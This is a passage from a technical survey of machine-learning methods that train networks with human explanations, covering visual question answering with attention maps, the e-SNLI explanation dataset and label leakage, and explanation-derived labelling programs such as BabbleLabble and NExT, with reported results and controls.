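where λ is the strength of the penalty. This is smallest at p = r/(1 + λ). Every score is divided by the same number, so the highest one stays the highest. The gain therefore probably comes from the disturbance that a short period of extra training causes, not from anything the penalty teaches.

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, showed that a high score on VQA-CP can mean little. Answer frequencies in its test set are roughly the inverse of those in training. A program that guessed at random, favouring answers that were rare in training, got 83% of the yes/no questions right, more than any of the published methods in their comparison, but almost none of the open-ended ones. VQA-CP also has no validation set, so many researchers had used the test set to choose their settings. This favours settings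 that happen to reverse the usual answers.

Teney and colleagues noticed another possible cause of the gains. The questions with human attention maps happen to have answers distributed more like those in the test set, so further training on them might help whatever regions are used. But this cannot explain all the gains, because the penalty without regions also worked on a random sample of questions and, at 48.2%, on the whole training set.

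The detailed results show small signs that human regions helped. On the open-ended questions, SCR scored 48.0% with human regions and 45.1% with random ones. This difference doesn't appear in the overall figures because random regions did better on yes/no questions. On the original data, where the usual answers stay the same, HINT lost about three points with human regions and five with random ones. Shrestha and colleagues did not report significance tests for these comparisons. They rejected the evidence that HINT and SCR had taught networks where to look, but not the idea of teaching them to do so.

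### VisFIS and its own random control

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, replied with a method that improved accuracy with human regions and not with random ones. It divides the regions of each training image into important and unimportant ones and adds four objectives to the usual loss:

- **Sufficiency:** the network should give the correct answer when it receives only the important regions.
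- **Uncertainty:** when it receives only the unimportant regions, it should spread its probability evenly over all the answers.
- **Invariance:** the slopes for unimportant regions should be close to zero, much as in the gradient penalty.
- **Alignment:** the network's importance scores should be roughly proportional to the human ones.

The program removes a region by replacing all its numbers with −1. The sufficiency and uncertainty objectives therefore train the network on large changes to its input, whereas a slope describes the effect of only a tiny change.

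The main test used CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated images with exact masks of the relevant objects. As in VQA-CP, the usual answers in the shifted test differed from those in training, but Ying and colleagues chose their settings on separate data that resembled the training set. In one control, they hid random regions during training and used no importance scores. In the other, they trained with all of VisFIS but used random importance scores.

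| Training | Ordinary test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 71.4% | 36.8% |
| HINT | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| SCR | 71.5% | 37.3% |
| Random masking | 71.7% | 39.1% |
| VisFIS | 72.8% | 43.8% |
| VisFIS with random scores | 69.7% | 33.3% |

With random scores, VisFIS did worse than training on labels alone, so regularisation of any kind cannot account for its gain, and the content of the explanations mattered. But random scores can themselves do harm, because they will often mark the relevant object as unimportant, and the uncertainty objective then trains the network to be unsure when that object is in view. Random masking is the fairer comparison. It produced 2.3 points of the 7-point gain, so the other 4.7 points depended on knowing which regions mattered.

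VisFIS also improved accuracy on the ordinary test, as expected of a network that makes better use of the image. On two sets of real photographs, its gains on shifted tests were smaller (3.1 and 2.5 points), and training with random scores again did worse than training with labels alone. For LXMERT, a stronger network already trained on many images and captions, the gain on CLEVR-XAI was only 1.1 points.

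### Plausible maps and "right reason" measures

Selvaraju and colleagues attributed HINT's success to the closer match between the network's importance map and the human one. Ying and colleagues found that, across their networks, this match by itself was only weakly related to accuracy. VisFIS had the highest accuracy on CLEVR-XAI, yet its maps matched the human marks less well than those of the network trained on labels alone.

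They then looked at four million individual predictions and also measured how faithful each map was. A map counted as faithful if the network stayed confident when given only the regions the map ranked highly, and lost confidence without them. Among the most faithful maps, the answer was correct about 90% of the time when the map was also very plausible, and about 12.5% of the time when it was very implausible. Among unfaithful maps, plausibility was essentially unrelated to accuracy. This correlation does not prove that making faithful maps more plausible improves the answers.

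Ying and colleagues also used three measures of whether a network is right for the right reasons: how accurate it is with only the important regions, how confident it remains with only the unimportant ones, and how often its answer stays the same when unimportant regions are added or removed. VisFIS improved all three, raising accuracy with only the important regions from 48.8% to 76.7%.

To test whether these measures help identify networks that will cope with new conditions, Ying and colleagues used them to predict accuracy on the shifted test across about a hundred networks. Ordinary accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.86 with shifted accuracy. Adding the three measures gave 0.85, so they did not improve the prediction. Individually, the measures had correlations of 0.33, 0.02 and 0.16 with shifted accuracy.

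One likely reason is that a network can learn to do well on these measures directly. Random masking, which uses no human marks, raised accuracy when the network was given only the important regions to 73.6%, nearly as high as VisFIS did, because the network was used to images with parts missing. The shifted test also changed the usual answers rather than the irrelevant objects, so it may not have tested everything the measures capture. Still, a network can pass tests that alter the input without being any better prepared for a different kind of change.

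### Missing objects and stricter tests

Later work on this problem has concentrated on measuring which parts of the image networks use. Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, count an answer as grounded only if it stays the same when the network receives only the relevant objects and changes when the network receives only the irrelevant ones. A network that ignores the image would always meet the first condition but fail the second.

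Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found a fault in the training data that affects all these methods. A person may mark a cow in the photograph, but the network receives only the object detector's output, and the detector may have missed the cow or misidentified it. In GQA, a large set of questions about real photographs, only 30% of the training questions had all their relevant objects correctly detected. The usual way of transferring marks to regions, by how much they overlap, made the problem worse because more than half of the regions it labelled relevant were not.

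They repaired the training inputs by adding missing objects and correcting wrong ones, and tested on questions for which the detector had found everything relevant. On the shifted test, VisFIS improved on its baseline by 6.3 points, compared with 1.7 without the repairs. SCR's gain rose from 0.2 points to 1.8, and HINT went from a loss of 1.1 to a gain of 1.6. VisFIS also did 2.4 points better with correctly identified regions than with regions chosen by overlap, which suggests that it mattered which regions were marked. But the repairs did not consistently help on questions with human attention maps, where the relevant objects are harder to identify.

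Reich and Schultz did not repeat the training with random regions as a control. Shrestha and colleagues had urged later researchers to do this, and Ying and colleagues had done it. Friedrich and colleagues had tried arbitrary masks on images of digits and clothes, but the control had not become standard by 2024. Without it, we cannot tell how much of the small gains from HINT and SCR on repaired data came from the regions.

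Shifted tests have also remained a weak check. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) examined four such tests, including VQA-CP, and found that networks could answer many of the questions without grounding. On a shifted version of GQA, UpDn answered 44.6% of the questions correctly, but only 14.9% of its answers were both correct and grounded. Reich and Schultz built a stricter test that keeps the question the same but changes the relevant object in the network's input, for instance from a cat to a dog. The correct answer changes with the object, so this is close to a direct test of whether the network relies on that object.

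UpDn scored only 16.3% on it. After training on repaired inputs, it scored 64.4%, and under 3% of its answers were correct without being grounded. The researchers used the annotations of relevant objects only to ensure that the input contained the information needed for each answer. Beyond that, the network learned from the labels, with no penalty for depending on the wrong regions. The task was easier than working from a photograph, because the input described each object by its name and attributes. But the result suggests that some networks ignored the image because it often lacked the information they needed.

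## Training a network to write the explanation: the e-SNLI dataset

Unlike a marked region, a written explanation can include facts that aren't in the picture. The most direct way to train a network on such explanations is to have it write them. In 2018 Oana-Maria Camburu and colleagues made this possible on a large scale with e-SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 labelled sentence pairs with human-written explanations.

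### Pairs of sentences and reasons for their labels

The task is natural language inference. A network reads a premise and a hypothesis and has to decide whether the second follows from the first. There are three possible labels:

- **Entailment:** the premise implies the hypothesis. "A woman is walking her dog in the park" entails "A person is in the park".
- **Contradiction:** the premise rules the hypothesis out, as with the race dog on the track and the dog in its yard, a pair that comes from this dataset.
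- **Neutral:** the premise does neither. If two doctors are operating on a patient, they may or may not be operating on a man.

The pairs came from an older dataset, SNLI, whose makers had shown crowd workers the caption of a photograph and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. According to Kumar and Talukdar's *NILE* (2020), workers added the explanations by first highlighting the words in a pair that could explain its label, then writing a sentence using those words. For the surgery pair, the explanation was "Not every patient is a man". Some explanations only repeated the premise or the hypothesis. After Kumar and Talukdar removed these, about 532,000 of the 549,000 training pairs were left.

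In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a doctoral thesis built partly on this dataset, Camburu found that networks could write their own explanations but mostly did not perform better when trained with explanations.

### Two orders

Write x for the pair of sentences, y for the label and e for the explanation. The dataset's creators tried two designs, which split the probability of the label and explanation differently:

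- **Predict then explain:** p(y | x) · p(e | x, y). The network chooses a label from the pair, then writes an explanation for that label.
- **Explain then predict:** p(e | x) · p(y | e). One network writes an explanation without being given a label. A second network, trained separately, reads only the explanation and chooses the label.

They also read the explanations for 100 test pairs and judged whether they were correct:

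| Design | Correct labels | Explanations judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.0% | None written |
| Predict then explain | 84.0% | About 35% |
| Explain then predict | 81.7% | About 64% |

The two designs differed in the order of their steps, and only the explain-then-predict network could look back at individual words while it wrote. Without that ability, only about half of its explanations were correct.

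In the first design, the formula for the label, p(y | x), does not contain the explanation, so the network could compute its label from one set of features and its explanation from another. In the two-feature example, it could copy x₂ to get the label and write "the label copies the first number" every time. Both parts of the loss would be zero on the training data, but the label would be wrong whenever the features differed. The explanations can influence the label only indirectly, through the many weights that both outputs share. Learning to write about race tracks might make those weights more useful for labelling.

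In the second design, the label network's only input is the explanation, so changing the explanation can change the label. However, the label may depend on the explanation's wording rather than the reason it gives. If explanations of contradictions tend to be worded in a particular way, the label network can learn to recognise that wording.

### Better explanations, same accuracy

The first networks trained on e-SNLI were small by later standards. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) used T5, a language model already trained on a large amount of web text. They put the word "explain" in front of the input and trained the model to write the label followed by the explanation. Their largest version, with 11 billion weights, labelled 92.3% of the e-SNLI test pairs correctly, compared with a previous best of 91.6%. Human raters accepted 90% of its explanations, but only 78% of those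 people had written for the dataset.

The explanations contributed little to the accuracy, however. When Narang and colleagues kept all the labels but cut the training explanations to as few as 100, accuracy on e-SNLI stayed roughly constant. Training on hundreds of thousands of human explanations improved the explanations the model wrote but did not noticeably improve its accuracy. Narang and colleagues also warned that the model could be making up explanations that sounded reasonable.

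Direct comparisons gave the same result. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, trained a smaller T5 with 220 million weights. It scored 90.95% on e-SNLI with labels only and 90.81% when it also wrote explanations. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, used the same size of model and got 91.01% with labels only and 91.14% or 91.20% with explanations, depending on whether the explanation was conditioned on the label. These differences are all smaller than the margin of error, which is about 0.6 points.

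Training a network to write explanations can even lower its accuracy. CoS-E, a smaller dataset than e-SNLI, pairs multiple-choice commonsense questions with human explanations. When Wiegreffe and colleagues trained T5 to write a label and an explanation as one piece of text, accuracy on the first version of CoS-E fell from 69.2% to 64.8%. Hase and colleagues saw no such loss on the same questions (68.8% without explanations and 69.3% with them). One likely reason is that their network answered and explained as two separate tasks, with a word at the start of the input indicating which one to do. The quality of the explanations may also limit what a network can gain from CoS-E. In the version Narang and colleagues used, one human explanation for the answer "printer" was "health complications", and raters accepted only 16% of the human explanations.

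Generating the explanation before the label reduced accuracy more. Wiegreffe and colleagues' explain-then-predict version of T5 scored 89.1% on e-SNLI and just 53.5% on CoS-E. They point out that the first network has to predict the label to write a fitting explanation, although it isn't trained to predict labels, and that the second network cannot correct a wrong prediction. The second network also doesn't receive the question. Even with human explanations, it got 84.8% of the CoS-E answers right, compared with 90.4% for a network given the question as well.

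### Explanations that give away the label

On e-SNLI, letting the label network read the pair as well as the explanation made much less difference. Wiegreffe and colleagues' network got 97.7% of the labels right from human explanations alone, and 98.7% with the pair as well. The explanations often give away the label, which is known as label leakage. Hase and colleagues estimate that this happens in about 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI and about 85% of those in CoS-E.

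Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) note in *Make Up Your Mind!* that many e-SNLI explanations follow a template for their label. "X implies Y" goes with entailment, "Just because X, doesn't mean Y" with neutral, and "One cannot X and Y simultaneously" with contradiction. A network can easily predict the label from such an explanation without knowing what X and Y are.

Leakage does not make an explanation bad, since a good reason for an answer will often reveal the answer. But it makes it hard to measure whether an explanation contains anything else. Hase and colleagues designed a measure for this, called leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS). It uses a second model, the simulator, which tries to predict the first model's answer ŷ. For each example, they check whether the simulator succeeds in three situations: when it reads the input x alone, when it reads the explanation ê alone,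 and when it reads both. Write 1[ŷ | x, ê] for a score of 1 if it succeeds with both and 0 if it fails, and likewise for the others. The benefit of an explanation is then

1[ŷ | x, ê] − 1[ŷ | x],

which is 1 if the explanation turns a failure into a success, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 otherwise. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator succeeds with the explanation alone. Hase and colleagues average the benefit separately over the leaking and non-leaking examples and give both groups equal weight:

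LAS = ½ (average benefit for leaking examples + average benefit for non-leaking examples).

For example, suppose eight of ten explanations leak. For those eight, the simulator succeeds six times from the input alone and eight times with the explanation, an average benefit of 2/8 = 0.25. For the other two, it succeeds twice from the input alone but only once with the explanation, an average benefit of −0.5. Without the adjustment, the explanations seem to help, because successes rise from eight to nine. The LAS is ½(0.25 − 0.5) = −0.125, or −12.5 points, because the explanations that did not give away the answer lowered the simulator's accuracy more than the others raised it.

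On e-SNLI, human explanations and those T5 wrote after choosing a label both scored 4.3 points. When T5 wrote explanations as a separate task, without reference to its own label, they scored −15.8, because those that did not leak tended to mislead the simulator. The highest score, 6.7, came from a system that wrote one explanation for each possible label and then chose among them.

These scores are not very stable. If 97% of the human explanations leak, only about 300 of the 9,824 test examples determine half of the human explanations' score. When Hase and colleagues retrained the models with two other random seeds, the score of −15.8 became −5.6 with one and −4.7 with the other. With a different simulator, the score for human explanations fell from 4.3 to −1.1.

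LAS measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict the answer, not reliance, so a network that uses a shortcut and then writes a good justification can still score well. Human ratings are no better a guide. When Hase and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate explanations on a five-point scale, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

### Looking for a link inside the network

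Wiegreffe and colleagues reasoned that if the same process produces the label and the explanation, whatever disturbs one should disturb the other. They ran two tests on versions of T5 that wrote a label followed by an explanation.

In the first test, they added random noise to the numbers that represent each input word. On CoS-E, label accuracy and explanation quality both stayed stable until the variance of the noise reached about 15, and both had dropped sharply by 20. In the second, they used gradients to find the words that mattered most for the label, hid those words, and retrained the network. The quality of its explanations fell more than when they hid random words. Hiding the words that mattered most for the explanation likewise lowered label accuracy.

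Wiegreffe and colleagues present these results as necessary but not sufficient conditions for a faithful explanation. The noise test is the weaker of the two. In one of their examples, a question about eating a hamburger with friends, noise with a variance of 20 garbled the network's output and left no recognisable answer. Noise that strong would probably ruin any two outputs of the same network, related or not. The test with hidden words is more specific, but a label and an explanation could both depend on "track" and "yard" without the label depending on the fact that yards do not usually contain race tracks.

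### Snowboarding is and is not done outside

The explain-then-predict design allows a more direct check, because its labels have to come from its explanations. Camburu and colleagues searched for inputs that would make such a network write contradictory explanations. They turned an explanation the network had written into a contradictory statement, either by deleting "not" or by moving its content into the template for another label. A second network, trained to produce hypotheses from explanations, then proposed a hypothesis that might lead to that statement. They gave this hypothesis to the original network and checked whether it wrote exactly the contradictory statement.

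One premise describes a man in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the network wrote "Snowboarding is done outside" and answered "entailment". For "The guy is outside", it wrote "Snowboarding is not done outside" and answered "contradiction".

The search started from the 9,824 test pairs and found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. Camburu and colleagues checked 100 of them and judged the hypothesis realistic in 82, which suggests about 443 realistic contradictions in total. Such contradictions are hard to come across by chance, and three attempts to find some by hand failed.

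Contradictory explanations show that an explanation is unfaithful or that the network reached an answer in a faulty way, but not which. In the snowboarding case, the wrong label matches the wrong explanation, as it should if the label depends on the text. But the network's explanations were inconsistent about where people snowboard. It may have first settled on the label "contradiction" for a reason unrelated to snowboarding, then produced a sentence of the kind that usually goes with that label. If so, the explanation mainly passed the label from one network to the other.

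### Reasons written by a larger model

Hase and Bansal's survey found no gains from written explanations as targets, but agents in simulated worlds have since learned better by predicting explanations, and there has been a much-cited success with text. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, took their explanations from PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights, instead of from people. They gave PaLM about ten worked examples for each task and had it write out its reasoning. For a question about how much carpet a room still needs, the reasoning would include the formula for area. They then trained T5 models with the loss

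L = L_label + λ · L_explanation,

where λ sets the weight of the explanations. As in Hase and colleagues' version, a marker at the start of the input told T5 whether to give the label or write the explanation. At prediction time it gave only the label, so using explanations did not slow it down.

They report results for the 220-million-weight T5 on two inference datasets, one set of commonsense questions, and one set of arithmetic problems. ANLI, the harder of the inference datasets, consists of pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models.

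| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | Commonsense | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.38% | 43.58% | 62.19% | 62.63% |
| Explanation and label as one text | 88.88% | 43.50% | 61.37% | 63.00% |
| Explanation and label as separate tasks | 89.51% | 49.58% | 63.29% | 65.50% |
| Separate tasks, explanations from a 20-billion-weight model | 89.12% | 48.15% | 63.25% | 63.00% |

Keeping the two tasks separate clearly mattered, which fits the difference between Wiegreffe and colleagues' results on CoS-E and those of Hase and colleagues. But separation cannot fully explain the gains, because Hase and colleagues also kept the tasks separate and found no significant gain from human explanations.

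The gain on e-SNLI may come more from a weak baseline than from the explanations. Hsieh and colleagues got 88.38% with labels only, while three other groups had reached about 91% with T5 models of the same size, with or without explanations, which is higher than even the best result in the table. Hsieh and colleagues also report that their method, using 12.5% of the e-SNLI training data, outperformed ordinary training on all of it. However, Hase and colleagues had scored 88.14%, close to that 88.38%, with 10% of the data and no explanations.

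The six-point gain on ANLI is harder to dismiss. The baseline was only about ten points above guessing, so much was left to learn, and PaLM's reasoning may have contained knowledge that the labels did not. The results with the smaller teacher are some evidence that the content of the explanations matters. Its explanations produced about three quarters of the gain on ANLI but almost none of the gain on arithmetic, where a wrong step makes an explanation useless.

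Hsieh and colleagues did not train on random explanations, so the size of this effect is uncertain. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues described earlier, words sampled from machine-written reasons kept part of the benefit. Hsieh and colleagues' results also don't show that T5's answers depend on PaLM's reasons. T5 answers without writing an explanation, so there is no text to edit to see whether the answer changes.

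### Human against machine-written explanations

Hsieh and colleagues did not compare PaLM's explanations with human ones, although e-SNLI contains human explanations for every pair. When Hartmann and Sonntag surveyed the field in 2022, they found almost no studies that compared types of explanation or ways of using them. One such study found that highlights and written explanations from e-SNLI gave similar results, perhaps because the annotators had been told to build their sentences from the highlighted words.

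*Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) compares human explanations from e-SNLI with explanations by four language models. Explanations from all four models improved classification. The best, which GPT-4o wrote without seeing any examples, raised accuracy by 19.4 percentage points over no explanations, 9.6 points less than the human explanations did. Gemma 2's explanations helped least, with gains of 8 to 9 points.

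By these figures, human explanations raised accuracy by 29 points. No study that used e-SNLI explanations as targets has found a gain close to that, and a T5 trained on labels alone has only about nine points left to gain. Such a large difference would be expected if the classifiers read the explanations as part of their input, because they can then rely mostly on a sentence that gives away the label. In that case, the human explanations may have produced higher accuracy because they reveal more about the label, since people wrote them to justify labels already known to be correct. Testing which explanations teach more would require training identical networks on each kind and withholding the explanations at prediction time.

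## Turning written explanations into automatic labelling rules

A network that learns to write explanations may never use them to choose its labels. Another approach turns each explanation into a small program that labels new examples, so the explanation determines the network's training labels. In their 2022 survey, Hartmann and Sonntag call this the dominant way of learning from written explanations. It works best when labels are scarce and unlabelled examples are plentiful.

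### From a sentence to a program

Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018), in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, introduced a system called BabbleLabble. One of its tasks was to decide whether a sentence from a news article suggests that two people named in it are married. The slides for their talk, *Babble Labble* (Hancock, Varma and colleagues, 2018), give the example of a sentence that places Tom Brady in New York "with his wife Gisele Bündchen". The annotator answers yes, because the words "his wife" are right before person 2. BabbleLabble then takes five steps:

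1. **Parse.** A parser with 200 hand-written rule templates translates the explanation into every program it could mean, skipping words it does not recognise. "Right" can mean "immediately" or "to the right", so one program looks for "his wife" immediately before the second name and another looks for it to the right of that name.
2. **Filter.** The system runs each program on the annotated sentence and discards any that does not give the annotator's label. Here "his wife" is to the left of Bündchen's name, so the second reading goes. The system also discards programs that give every example the same label or that duplicate another program. If several programs from one explanation remain, it keeps the one that applies to the fewest examples.
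3. **Label.** The surviving program answers yes when "his wife" comes immediately before the second name, and otherwise abstains. The system runs it on 22,195 unlabelled pairs of names, along with the programs from other explanations.
4. **Combine.** A statistical model estimates how accurate each program is and turns the programs' votes on each pair into a probability that the two people are married.
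5. **Train.** A classifier learns to predict these probabilities from the sentences. At prediction time it works alone, without the programs.

Thirty such explanations produced 156 candidate programs, 10% of which were correct translations. The filters left 19 programs, 84% of which were correct.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

It may seem impossible to estimate a program's accuracy without knowing the correct labels, but the programs' agreement with one another provides evidence. Suppose three programs vote on every pair and make their mistakes independently. Two programs with accuracies a and b agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens at a rate of

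ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

If the three pairs of programs agree 74%, 66% and 62% of the time, and every program is better than chance, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%.

Hancock and colleagues use a more general model that allows for abstentions. It gives each program a weight, chosen to make the observed pattern of votes as probable as possible. The probability of "yes" for a pair is then

e^Y / (e^Y + e^N),

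where Y is the total weight of the programs that vote yes and N the total weight of those that vote no. One annotator's rule answers no if a sentence mentions more than two people and has "actor" or "actress" to the left of one of the names. If this program has a weight of 0.5 and the "his wife" program a weight of 2, a pair on which they disagree gets a probability of 0.82. A simple majority vote would be tied.

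### How many labels an explanation was worth

Hancock and colleagues tested how well the system could identify whether two people are married, whether a chemical causes a disease, and whether a kinase (a type of enzyme) influences a protein. Only 8% of the pairs of people were married, so a classifier that labelled every pair unmarried would be 92% accurate. They therefore measured F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of "yes" answers that are correct and R is the share of true cases that the classifier finds. The table gives F1 as a percentage. Thirty explanations took about as long to collect as 60 labels.

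| Task | 30 explanations | 60 labels | Labels needed to match 30 explanations | Labels per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriages | 50.1 | 15.9 | 3,000 to 10,000 | 100 to 333 |
| Chemicals and diseases | 42.3 | 32.6 | 1,000 to 3,000 | 33 to 100 |
| Kinases and proteins | 47.3 | 42.1 | 150 to 300 | 5 to 10 |

BabbleLabble needed 5 to 100 times fewer explanations than ordinary training needed labels. Hancock and colleagues describe this as training classifiers 5 to 100 times faster, but an explanation took twice as long as a label, so the speedup was half as large. Ordinary training also overtook BabbleLabble when it had enough labels, scoring 55.0 on the marriage task with 10,000.

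The comparison also leaves out some of the human work. Every method used a separate set of labelled examples to choose settings, 2,796 for the marriage task and 1,011 for the protein task. Ordinary training on 1,000 protein labels scored 57.6, so training on most of those 1,011 labels would probably have worked better. The explanations for the disease task were translated from programs in an earlier study, not given by annotators as reasons for labelling particular examples.

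Most of the benefit came from using the programs to label new data. When Hancock and colleagues instead gave the programs' outputs to a classifier as extra features, average F1 was 37.1, compared with 46.6 for BabbleLabble.

### Correct programs were hardly better

Hancock and colleagues tested how much the parser's mistakes mattered by replacing its output with correct programs written by hand. Average F1 rose only from 46.6 to 46.8, and on the marriage task it fell from 50.1 to 49.8.

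A program that translates an explanation correctly can be less accurate than a slightly different one. One annotator's explanation was that "husband" occurs right before the first person's name. The program that checked for this was 13.6% accurate, while one that checked before the second name was 66.2% accurate. When Hancock and colleagues changed one element of a correct program at a time, they found a more accurate version in 57% of cases. They used the test set to identify these versions, so this was an analysis rather than a practical method.

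Explanations therefore seem to have worked as starting points for finding useful rules, and the exact reason a person gave was often not the best one. But the programs could not be arbitrary, since average F1 fell to 31.2 without the filters. On marriages it was 15.7, about the same as training on 30 plain labels. Removing the filters only roughly approximates a control with random explanations, because the unfiltered set also contained programs that gave every example the same answer.

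### Approximate matching

People tend to give specific reasons, so a program that follows them strictly applies to few other sentences. *Learning from Explanations with Neural Execution Tree* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a restaurant review that is positive about the price because "fair" comes directly before "price". A strict program would miss "a fair enough price" and "reasonable price". On TACRED, a dataset of relations between people, organisations and other entities, the paper's strict programs were right 83% of the time but found only 14% of the relations.

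NExT scores how well a sentence fits each program, from 0 to 1. A small neural network compares phrases, so "executive director of" can match "chief executive of". A word slightly farther away than the program allows gets a reduced score, but conditions about left and right must still match exactly. If two conditions have scores p and q, the score for both holding is max(p + q − 1, 0), so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.7. The score for at least one holding is min(p + q, 1). Each sentence that no program matches exactly gets the label of the best-fitting program, and better matches count more in training.

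The table gives F1 for the same type of classifier trained on three sets of labels. The first set comes from people who spent as long labelling as others spent explaining.

| Dataset | Explanations | Human labels, equal time | Exact matches | Exact and approximate matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED | 170 | 30.4 | 41.4 | 45.6 |
| SemEval (relations) | 203 | 54.1 | 58.0 | 63.5 |
| Restaurant reviews | 45 | 71.4 | 71.1 | 75.8 |
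| Laptop reviews | 40 | 52.0 | 56.2 | 62.8 |

On TACRED, 170 explanations were about as useful as 2,500 labels, or 15 labels each. When Wang and colleagues allowed only exact phrase matches within NExT, it did barely better than the exact-match classifier, or did worse. The gain therefore depended on finding phrases similar to those in the explanations, though Wang and colleagues did not test random explanations. The advantage was also smaller with a stronger classifier, falling from 4.7 points to 1.5 on restaurant reviews when they used BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text. The same explanations did not help when Hase and Bansal had a model look them up at prediction time.

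### Checking each sentence against a list

Murty, Koh and Liang (2020), in *ExpBERT*, fed explanations directly to a language model instead of turning them into programs. For the marriage task they wrote 40 general statements, such as that two people had a wedding, have a daughter or are the same person. A version of BERT trained on natural language inference, the same task as in e-SNLI, reads each statement together with the input sentence and outputs 768 numbers that reflect how the two are related. For the Brady sentence, one statement would be "Tom Brady and Gisele Bündchen had a wedding". The 40 statements together give 30,720 numbers, from which a small classifier learns to predict human labels while BERT stays fixed.

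The explanations are part of the input here, but label leakage is not a concern, because every example comes with the same list. As a control, Murty and colleagues replaced words in the statements with random words:

| Statements | Marriages, F1 | Chemicals and diseases, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 49.7 |
| Random words | 56.4 | 49.6 |
| Real | 63.5 | 52.4 |

About a third of the gain on marriages remained, and none of the gain on diseases. On TACRED, 128 statements raised F1 from 64.7 to 67.9. On marriages, 2,000 labels and 40 statements did as well as 22,000 labels alone, so each statement replaced about 500 labels. Each statement took a minute or less to write.

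The explanations saved labels only when BERT's weights were kept fixed. Cui and Chen (2023), in *Exploring Automatically Perturbed Natural Language Explanations in Relation Extraction*, trained all of the weights and got an F1 of 75.5 on marriages without explanations and 76.0 with them. On diseases, the explanations lowered F1 from 57.8 to 56.9. Replacing every word in the explanations with a random one made little difference.

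Cui and Chen conclude that the statements help mainly by giving the network extra input, not through their meaning. The evidence for this is good when the whole network is trained. It is mixed when BERT is fixed, where random words did worse than real statements on marriages but just as well on diseases. Murty and colleagues had found random words worse on both. Cui and Chen also replaced the statements with a few meaningless input vectors and trained these on the labels, which gave 64.7 on marriages, slightly more than the real statements. But these vectors are not a random control, because training lets them absorb information from 22,000 labels. The result shows that plentiful labels can make the statements unnecessary, but the statements may still have contained useful information.

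### What the classifier learns from the labels

In BabbleLabble and NExT, the explanation determines many of the training labels, but the final classifier doesn't receive it as input. Whether the classifier learns the stated reason depends on the unlabelled data. In the two-feature example, a program based on "the label copies x₁" would determine the weights only if x₁ and x₂ differed in some unlabelled inputs.

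Real classifiers also learn cues that are not in the explanations. On the disease task, two of the features that Hancock and colleagues' classifier weighted most heavily were the phrases "could produce a" and "support diagnosis of", although none of those words appeared in any explanation. Learning such cues is part of the purpose, since the classifier has to classify sentences on which every program abstains. It scored 4.3 points higher on average than the programs' combined votes. This method can spread the effect of a reason to sentences that do not contain it, unlike rule distillation, where most training sentences carried no information about the rule.

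But the classifier can learn a shortcut in the same way. If sentences with "his wife" often come from reports about celebrities at public events, the classifier may learn to associate such events with marriage. To test directly whether it relies on "his wife", a tester could change the phrase to "his sister" in the Brady sentence and check whether the answer changes. With ExpBERT, a tester could also edit the statements after training. The experiments with random words do not test reliance on the statements, because they used a newly trained classifier for each version.

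### Language models as rule writers

Since 2023, language models have increasingly replaced the parser, and often the annotator too. In *DALL* (2026), people still supply the reasons, but in a structured form that the system can run directly. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) instead uses a language model to derive keyword rules from labelled sentences.

*ScriptoriumWS* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025; first presented at a workshop in 2023) tested whether human reasons still helped when Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, wrote the labelling programs for six datasets. Adding human rules of thumb to Codex's instructions improved the combined labels on two datasets and made them worse on four, including a version of the marriage task, where F1 fell from 32.5 to 31.5. Codex wrote only 4 to 11 programs per dataset for each type of instruction, so chance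 could explain much of the variation.

In *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation*, Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) have GPT-4.1 write keyword rules from a description of the task and the names of the labels, without any human explanations. Their system, EXPONA, combines these rules with simple classifiers trained on a small labelled set, and uses the same set to discard inaccurate rules. They compared the result with training on the labelled set alone, across eleven datasets. The largest gains in F1 were 15.7 points on YouTube comments and 11.3 on financial text, which had only 18 and 87 labelled examples. On the other nine datasets, which had between 77 and 1,800 labelled examples, the gain was at most 4.2 points.

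## Looking up past explanations at prediction time

BabbleLabble and NExT use explanations only to produce training labels, so the finished classifier works without them. A system can instead store the explanations and look up relevant ones whenever it labels a new example. It doesn't need an explanation of the new example or a parser to turn the stored explanations into programs. But it has to find explanations of other examples that fit the new one, and its classifier has to learn how to use them.

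### Borrowing explanations from other examples

*Towards Interpretable Natural Language Understanding with Explanations as Latent Variables* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2020) describes an early system of this kind. For each new sentence, it finds the ten explained sentences closest in meaning and gives their explanations to a BERT classifier along with the new sentence. This raised F1 from 78.3 to 80.7 on SemEval and from 64.7 to 65.9 on TACRED, the two relation datasets from the NExT experiments. On restaurant and laptop reviews, the gains were 2.4 and 2.8 points. Replacing 80% of the words in the explanations with random ones made the classifier do worse on both sets of reviews than BERT without explanations. The content of the explanations therefore mattered, though the random text may also have interfered with classification.

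During training, this system had access to the explanation for the example it was labelling. Hase and Bansal did not allow this, to avoid label leakage and to match prediction time, when new examples have no explanations.

Their system consists of two networks. The retriever turns the input x and each stored explanation e into lists of numbers, f(x) and f(e), and gives each explanation a weight:

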